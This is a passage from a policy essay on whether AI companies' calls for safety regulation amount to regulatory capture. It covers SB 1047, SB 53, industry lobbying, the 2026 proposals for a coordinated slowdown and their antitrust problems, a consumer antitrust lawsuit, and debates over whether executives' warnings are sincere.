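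Accusations of capture can also be a form of lobbying. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors who allege capture when it suits their interests, with Andreessen as one example. They also cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped to legitimise deregulating the ride-for-hire industry.

### What policy experts feared in 2024

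Wei and colleagues conducted the most direct study of capture in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

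In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss and how they frame it. For example, a company might tell Congress that regulation would make the US lose an "AI arms race" with China. It might also publish a voluntary safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2023, which then becomes the starting point for legislation. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which company money and computing power influence what universities study, came up in 10. Information management, in which companies disclose what helps them and withhold the rest, came up in nine.

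Most of the experts feared that the industry would use this influence to get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies weren't trying to protect their products with regulatory barriers because they hadn't yet turned them into successful businesses. The other said that such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, given how fast Anthropic's sales have grown, but the second is stronger now that training is more expensive.

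The experts suggested that some companies might ask for regulation because they sincerely care about public safety. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to require what they already did, so that their competitors had to bear the same expense. People close to the process had therefore considered the mechanism that worries Andreessen, but it wasn't their main worry.

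Wei and colleagues interviewed only seventeen experts and did not choose them at random. The counts show which channels the experts thought of when they saw a list, but don't measure how much each one changed policy. Most of the experts didn't think American policy was already captured, but there was hardly any policy to capture at the time, since no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI.

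### Licensing, SB 1047 and SB 53

The best-known evidence for the charge is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He called for outside audits and a new federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and was clearly ahead of its competitors, so it looked like a market leader asking the government to control which companies could follow it.

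Altman also told the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. This answers only part of the objection, because a licence limited to the most capable systems would have spared start-ups but still applied to OpenAI's closest challengers. It would have protected OpenAI more if the agency had routinely refused newcomers, as the old airline board did, than if it had licensed every developer who passed the tests.

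Congress never created the agency, so policy didn't change and no capture occurred. OpenAI later reversed its position, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. If licensing was a plan to shut out rivals, OpenAI abandoned it just as they were catching up, when it would have been most useful.

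California's SB 1047 was a better test, because companies had to take sides on an actual bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

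Most large companies didn't welcome this bill, although they should have if they wanted regulation as a barrier. OpenAI, Meta and trade associations representing large technology companies opposed it or raised concerns. Microsoft and Anthropic asked for substantial changes. After Wiener amended the bill in August, partly by removing a proposed regulatory office, Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was then a recent entrant, the kind of firm the barrier would supposedly keep out. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it.

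The bill had broad support from outside the industry, including from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. At least 113 current and former employees of the frontier companies also supported it, though many of their employers opposed it. In Yandle's terms, many of the bill's supporters were Baptists, who back a rule on moral grounds, and few were bootleggers, who profit from it.

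Opponents nevertheless presented the bill as a threat to small firms. It would have applied to a start-up only if the company spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million modifying a covered one. In a poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, respondents were told that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and 46% opposed it. Clear majorities supported the bill in polls that described it as a requirement for safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm.

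The concern about open-weight models was better founded. Yann LeCun said the bill would kill them. Developers can't control what others do with a model they publish, so they might have stopped publishing for fear of liability. The amendments reduced this risk by narrowing the duty to shut models down, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that the bill would make open models safer and more popular. But if Meta had responded by keeping its models private, users would have depended more on a few suppliers, whether or not any company had wanted that.

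The legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One of his reasons was the bill's size threshold, which legislators had included to protect small developers. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It drops the earlier bill's annual audits and shutdown requirement. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it.

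SB 53 fits the former staffer's description of a company that wants its existing practice written into law, since Anthropic first published a safety policy in 2023. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published such policies, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main competitors. The law also does little to keep out newcomers. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, even GPT-5 fell below its computing threshold, so a newcomer that followed the leaders as cheaply as Moonshot did could come close to the frontier without meeting the law's definition of a frontier developer.

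### Which way the industry's money has pushed

Companies' lobbyists may not ask for what the companies support at hearings. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They cite the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. One association spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI.

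Small companies lobby too. Two of the experts mentioned Mistral, a French start-up whose co-founder Cédric O, a former government minister, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. This resembles Stigler's example of oil refineries, where smaller firms got better terms than their size would have earned them in the market.

The frontier companies have quickly increased their spending on lobbying. OpenAI disclosed federal lobbying spending of $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported more than $26 million, though this covered all its lobbying, not just AI. These totals don't show what the companies asked for, which is clearer from their positions on particular bills. In 2025 lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to ban states from regulating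 AI for ten years. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

Election spending is easier to interpret, because the groups announce their aims. Leading the Future, a political committee funded mainly by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, began in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It opposes state regulation of AI in favour of a single national framework. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored a safety bill in New York. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees, which support state politicians friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two campaigns for lighter rules had over nine times that amount at that point, but Public First Action had other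 donors, so the real gap was somewhat smaller.

Up to early 2026, then, most of the industry's political spending went toward opposing strict rules. This is strong evidence against the claim that the large AI companies as a group were using safety regulation to shut out competitors, since companies that expected to profit from SB 1047 would hardly have paid lobbyists to stop it. The evidence is weaker against the charge that Anthropic hoped to gain from the rules it supported. Spending can't settle that question, because a company might have given the $20 million out of either sincerity or self-interest. The spending also doesn't show how a rule would affect the market once in force, and it predates the proposals of September 2026 and after, when several of the same companies began asking for joint action to slow down, including an antitrust waiver.

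Companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak, which Carpenter calls "corrosive capture" and which is closer to what the experts feared. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the obvious candidate. The legislature had passed the bill, most polls showed public support, and large companies had worked to defeat it. But the bill's opponents also included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, academics at the University of California and nine members of Congress from Newsom's own party. Newsom signed a related bill a year later, and nobody has shown that the companies' lobbying changed his mind. By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, corrosive capture is also unproven, though the evidence for it includes more spending and more actual lobbying than the evidence against the companies that asked for rules.

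## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development jointly

Until 2026, most proposed AI safety rules gave each company duties it could carry out alone. That year the heads of several frontier companies suggested rivals should agree on how fast to improve their products, and Amodei asked the government to relax competition law so they could discuss it. Economists usually call rivals that agree to hold back production a cartel, so the charge of self-interest is more concrete for these proposals than for SB 1047 or SB 53.

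### From safety tests to a slowdown

The first proposal of the year called for government regulation rather than an agreement between companies. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if something is wrong with them. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute would undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Axios' *Anthropic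 CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, so the companies wanted a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. The request would have required little of the companies, and it didn't specify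 who would decide when to use the tools.

Amodei proposed the slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believed that spending an extra year or two on safety research now could greatly reduce the danger.

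Amodei set out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to examine how it trained its models. He suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an evaluator, and committed Anthropic to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

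The second step raises the main antitrust problem, as Amodei acknowledged. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' talks, but that the government would at least need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later he said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, Stan reports, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Either this work was legal without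 an exemption or OpenAI was willing to take the legal risk.

### What a waiver would allow

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, "per se", meaning without considering any justification. Nicholas Felstead, who writes on antitrust and AI, warned in Lawfare in June 2026 that a court might put an agreed pause in this category.

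*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that companies could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, but that fear of antitrust action might deter them even where the benefits were clear. It argued that American policy could allow such work without giving up the core principles of competition law. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) added that policymakers already had the tools to do this.

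His argument works best for cooperation that leaves companies free to compete. If Anthropic shows OpenAI a method for detecting deceptive models, both can still release whatever they like, whereas an agreement not to train a stronger model before March would limit what they could release. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Felstead considers these conditions sensible, but he points out that they also make the pause look like a detailed agreement among competitors about when to bring products to market, which makes a court more likely to object.

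A good motive might not protect companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case, a professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. According to an expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), this decision arguably prevents the authorities from excusing a loss of competition because of its safety benefits.

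The Chamber, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether AI companies needed an exemption. Almost none wanted Congress to pass one. The most common answer was that guidance from the authorities would be enough, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert preferred guidance because the authorities can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition. The Chamber published only a handful of unsigned answers, which show the range of expert opinion but are weaker evidence of how common each view is. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer in private practice, also thinks that existing law gives the companies more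 room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

If these lawyers are right, the companies may not need a waiver for most safety conversations, but a waiver that covered only conversations might not protect an agreement to limit progress, which would need a broader one. Law360 reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This goes much further than the "narrow waiver" in Amodei's essay, so it is more reasonable to suspect a cartel. An American exemption would also leave the companies exposed in Europe, where, as Constantin notes, they have nobody to ask for one.

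### How a slowdown could pay

Suppose two competing companies each have sales of $15 billion a year and spend $10 billion a year developing new models. Ignoring other costs, each keeps $5 billion. If one halves its development spending and its sales fall to $9 billion because customers prefer the other's better models, it keeps $4 billion. If both halve their spending, neither loses customers and each keeps $10 billion. Their customers pay the same as before for models that improve more slowly.

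Two companies that sincerely feared their own models would face the same figures. Each would want to slow down but couldn't afford to do it alone, and both would earn more if they did it together. The profit therefore doesn't show why they slowed down. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible assurance for companies afraid of losing customers, but the chance to hold back together without losing business to each other also attracts companies to cartels.

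A cartel must also keep out newcomers, who could otherwise win its customers with better products. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust authorities, made this point on 15 September when he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The exemption would let them coordinate, and the regulations would protect them from challengers. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. His argument depends on the regulations, since a rule that applies only to the largest developers wouldn't keep newcomers out.

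Matt Stoller wrote *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) the day before Amodei's essay appeared. He accuses AI executives of engineering a panic just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the companies are probably unprofitable and notes that they compete fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese open models. Companies in that position would have good reason to want a truce. Stoller grants that the technology is improving and that dangerous things have happened, but he sees a more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how society governs it.

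His account of the companies' finances is questionable, since Karpf reports that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row. A truce among American companies would also leave them competing with cheaper Chinese models, and might give Chinese developers time to catch up. The truce would be more profitable if the government also held those developers back. Amodei does want the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China, although he gives national security as the reason.

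### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers to these services in the United States. They allege that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They say this harmed them because a subscription is worth less when the model improves more slowly. They are asking for a jury trial, three times their losses, and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

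The plaintiffs rely on public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan reports that they say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the proposal, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's statement about several weeks of joint work was the confirmation. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies showed they knew their plan was legally risky by raising the need for a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one. If courts accepted this argument, companies would have a reason not to ask for permission in future.

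The plaintiffs object that the companies made an agreement among themselves before any public body had approved it. They don't claim that the companies' fears are false. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies controlled its safety. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. American law generally protects such lobbying, even when the resulting statute would reduce competition.

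The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. A company may legally copy a competitor's decision if it decides independently. Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly supported a general idea, but it isn't clear that any of them promised to delay a particular model. Altman's promise about evaluators didn't limit any company's output. Lehane's statement is better evidence, though much depends on whether the companies spent those weeks discussing safety methods or release dates. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how good the products would have been without the agreement. In late September the case was still at the complaint stage, and no court had tested the plaintiffs' theory.

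### Who sets the pace and who checks it

Karpf is less concerned with antitrust law than with who would supervise the companies. Amodei compared his evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires their presence and the government can impose severe fines. METR would be at Anthropic only by invitation. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority there "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

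Pay creates another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if they earn the same, the money will come from people heavily invested in the company's success. He expects the relationship between the company and its evaluators to resemble that between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

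These objections are strong against a voluntary scheme but weaker against a mandatory one. Amodei supports both, and has called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. A law could give evaluators a public salary, forbid companies to dismiss them, and make them wait several years before working for a company they had inspected. Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself doesn't fit well with the June essay, which proposed letting the government block a model. It fits the second step of the September plan better, because companies would work out the limits among themselves.

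Karpf would instead prefer public authorities to enforce the law more aggressively. He cites Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden and argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause. But liability usually comes after the harm, so it works better for defective products than for engineered pandemics.

Hanley and Rao also reject an exemption, and offer their structure for safety talks as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Their position is close to that of the Chamber's experts, though antimonopoly writers and a business lobby seldom agree about antitrust. If companies can already talk about safety, they should have to explain what an exemption would let them do that the law now forbids. The answer would probably be to limit output, and the objection to that is that public officials should set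 the limit, not the companies.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. The assembly would have no commercial interest in the result. However, it would still need some government to enforce its decisions, or it would have no more power over Anthropic than METR has.

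### The Accord, the leaked bill and Anthropic's delay

The Trump administration rejected the exemption but made its own agreement with the industry. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Its commitments are voluntary, and the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

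The Accord looks less like a cartel than Amodei's second step does. Its commitments don't limit anyone's output, and the six companies include Meta, whose chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown. But letting a company hire its own auditor raises the Arthur Andersen problem again. The government plans to issue minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. These could help if they also cover the auditors' independence.

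On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence, whereas Amodei's June essay had called for the government to authorise and inspect any private testers. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The June essay had referred to "unacceptable risks", a much lower standard. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

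Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. This fits what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, in which an industry keeps regulation weak, better than the usual charge that Anthropic wants strict rules in order to shut out competitors, because weak rules shut out hardly anyone. Part of the bill also has a more innocent explanation. Amodei had asked in June for protection against arbitrary decisions, which a court hearing would provide. That same summer the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Nolan reports that the government was restricting frontier models at the time with few rules and little transparency.

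On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The main change from September was that he now proposed limiting speed by statute. A law that required companies to slow down would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

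Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. These steps are roughly what Sacks had dared the company to do, but on a small scale. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The rest of the industry did not stop, and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continued.

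### Telling a safeguard from a cartel

Most of these proposals could serve the public or the companies, depending on details that nobody has settled.

| Proposal | Who would gain | Who would pay | What would make it a public safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests, with a power to block models (June) | The public, and companies that already test thoroughly | Large developers that test less | Companies can't choose their testers, and small developers are exempt |
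| Embedded evaluators (September) | The public, and companies that want to be trusted | Each company, in money and lost secrecy | Companies can't dismiss evaluators or edit their reports |
| Agreed limits under a waiver (September) | The public if the danger is real, and established companies either way | Customers, and any newcomer the limits cover | A public body sets the limits and an end date |
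| White House Accord (September) | Companies that prefer promises to laws | The companies that hire auditors | Published standards, with penalties for breaking them |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Developers that would escape some state laws | States, and the public if federal rules are weaker | The government can act before a disaster is imminent |
| Legal speed limit on self-improvement (November) | The public, and companies that are behind in automated research | Companies that are ahead in it | The limit covers models that companies use only internally |
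| Anthropic's own delay (November) | Its competitors | Anthropic and its customers | There is no agreement with competitors |

The agreed limits are the hardest to judge. Amodei answers the charge that they would protect incumbents by arguing that limits on only the best models help challengers. That depends on the kind of limit. In May the best open-weight model was seven points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. If a rule capped every model at the leader's current score for a year, the challenger could close the gap. If a rule instead let every developer improve by at most five points a year, the challenger could never catch a leader that kept improving at the permitted speed. Amodei's September essay refers to limits on the rate of progress, so his argument holds only if weaker developers may improve faster.

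Even a limit on the best models would help challengers less than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train their models on the output of American models and could steal American methods. They count this as an advantage because it answers the worry that China would overtake the US. But challengers that rely on imitation would also have less to imitate. And if the limit applied only to released models, a leader could keep improving its models in private, increasing its advantage while its products seemed to lose their lead.

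Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so its opponents attack plans its supporters don't hold, and its supporters promise benefits that might never appear. The companies can't yet agree even on what to measure. On the day Amodei's sequel came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text.

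Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. A company that already relied heavily on that method could keep improving its models under such a limit for longer than one that relied on predicting text. The choice of measure would therefore help decide which company had to slow down, so both companies now proposing measures have a stake in it.

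## Whether company warnings are insincere or distracting

Much of the suspicion about the 2026 proposals rests on a guess about what Amodei and the other executives behind them believe. If they don't really fear their own products, their warnings are a way of selling something. The complaint that the warnings are a distraction would apply even if every warning were honest. The evidence on sincerity is mostly biographical, and the best evidence on distraction comes from survey experiments.

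### Advertising, a share sale or a monopoly

Critics who doubt the companies' sincerity disagree about what the companies want. Some think the warnings are advertising, because an AI that could kill everyone sounds capable enough to do a firm's office work. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, credits the columnist Matt Levine with observing that Altman's talk of a technology powerful enough to end the world makes a very good sales pitch.

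Others point to the stock market. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) contrasts the company's "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" with its trillion-dollar share sale. Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing.

The most common version of this charge is that companies warn of danger to secure a monopoly. The conservative commentator Ann Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, treats Stigler's theory as proven and argues that scaremongering always comes before regulation that favours large companies. She writes that from 1938 to 1978 American airlines warned that new competitors would neglect safety and planes would crash. Taxi drivers said that Uber would expose passengers to sexual predators.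 Philip Morris, which sold half of America's cigarettes, lobbied for a law that banned free samples, billboards and branded merchandise, which a new brand might have used to become known.

Eric Miller's Washington Examiner article applies the idea to Anthropic. He compares Amodei to a maker of patented drugs who designs an approval process that makes generics too expensive to bring to market. He objects to tests and paperwork, to Amodei's warning to senators about open-source models, and to Amodei's support for export controls on chips. Miller thinks the controls have mainly spurred China to build its own chip industry, which makes them a poor fit for a plan to crush competition. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), in the same newspaper, argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary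 rate.

These versions partly conflict, because a company that wants to impress customers would prefer calm regulators, while one that wants a protected market would prefer alarmed ones. The share sale could at most explain why the warnings grew louder in 2026, not why they began. Almost a year before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) accused Amodei of wanting the kind of regulation the company could afford.

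### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long been part of the AI safety community, answered the critics in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He gives three reasons for thinking all these stories are false: experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, the company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and a real plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

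Alexander cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, as evidence that people outside the companies are worried. Over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Hinton and Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023. They shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, who isn't worried and who, Alexander notes, runs a $3 billion AI company.

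This is good evidence that the companies' marketing departments didn't invent the fear, but Alexander overstates how independent his witnesses are. He says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely. Researchers outside the companies may also have a financial interest in the fear, since those who work for safety non-profits would lose their jobs if everyone stopped worrying. Donors from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, fund much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, and the movement also supplied early money and staff to OpenAI and Anthropic.

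Money of this kind can explain only some of the concern. Hinton and Bengio were already famous and didn't need grants, and most of the surveyed academics presumably live on university salaries. Some people may also have sought out safety jobs because they were already worried.

The second answer is historical, and Alexander starts with Amodei. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a debate about the risk of superintelligence whose transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working on safety at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body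 like NATO. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

So Amodei wanted rival laboratories to cooperate on safety when OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to protect, nine years before he asked for an antitrust waiver. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he invented the fear to sell shares or shut out start-ups. He could still be choosing when and how to express it now with Anthropic's interests in mind.

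Early sincerity is also a poor guide to what an executive will say later. In February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but he reversed his stance on licensing between 2023 and 2025. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but a cynic would also have expected his message to change with the company's position.

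Philosophers give Alexander's third answer some support. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that deliberately using distant dangers to hide present ones would be risky for a company, because a frightened public would probably demand more regulation immediately. Anthropic's experience fits this. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, June 2026) described the government's ability to shut the company down as a difficulty for its share sale. A chief executive who cared only about the share price would be unlikely to ask for the government to have more power of that kind.

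The price rise on 30 November is weak evidence for the other side. Investors may have expected the rules to protect Anthropic, but Amodei also announced a training delay and a pause in releases that day, which shareholders would normally dislike. Isolating the essay's effect would require comparing Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies and checking for other news.

Still, this is the least convincing part of Alexander's reply. Companies do adopt bad plans, and using warnings as advertising is quite a sensible plan, since it works without any new law. Warnings can also bring in money without anyone planning it. Karpf thinks this is happening. He rejects the idea that the warnings are just marketing and says the people giving them "do believe what they are saying", but he regards another round of hype as a by-product.

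Comparing what Anthropic tells different audiences would be more revealing. In *AI #192*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who shares the fear of extinction, noted that the message in the company's October share filing differed from its other rhetoric. Some difference is innocent, because a prospectus, unlike an essay about extinction, has to discuss sales. But if Anthropic told investors that a danger was remote while telling Congress that it was close, that would count heavily against the company.

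### Resignations

People who leave AI companies to warn about them are useful witnesses because many of them risk or give up money to do it. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit for research on keeping AI under control, and later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this might cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares, but Kokotajlo refused before he knew whether he would keep his. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars, and said the company was "gambling with our lives".

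Sacks's suggestion that someone orchestrated Coxon's departure is hard to reconcile with these facts. Coxon would have had to give up a fortune to raise the value of shares he no longer stood to receive, and do so by accusing the company of recklessness. Karpf makes the more modest objection that Coxon would probably have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. That would mean Coxon gave up less by leaving, though few non-profits can match Anthropic's pay.

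Resignations are much better evidence of sincerity than of danger. Frontier companies employ thousands of people, and those who aren't worried have no reason to resign in protest, so the public hears mainly from those who are. A former employee may know how carelessly a company tests its models but know no more than an outsider about whether a future model will escape control.

The warnings do attract attention. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September. He also cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI gained more public prominence in a week than in the previous year.

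### The interests of those who deny the risk

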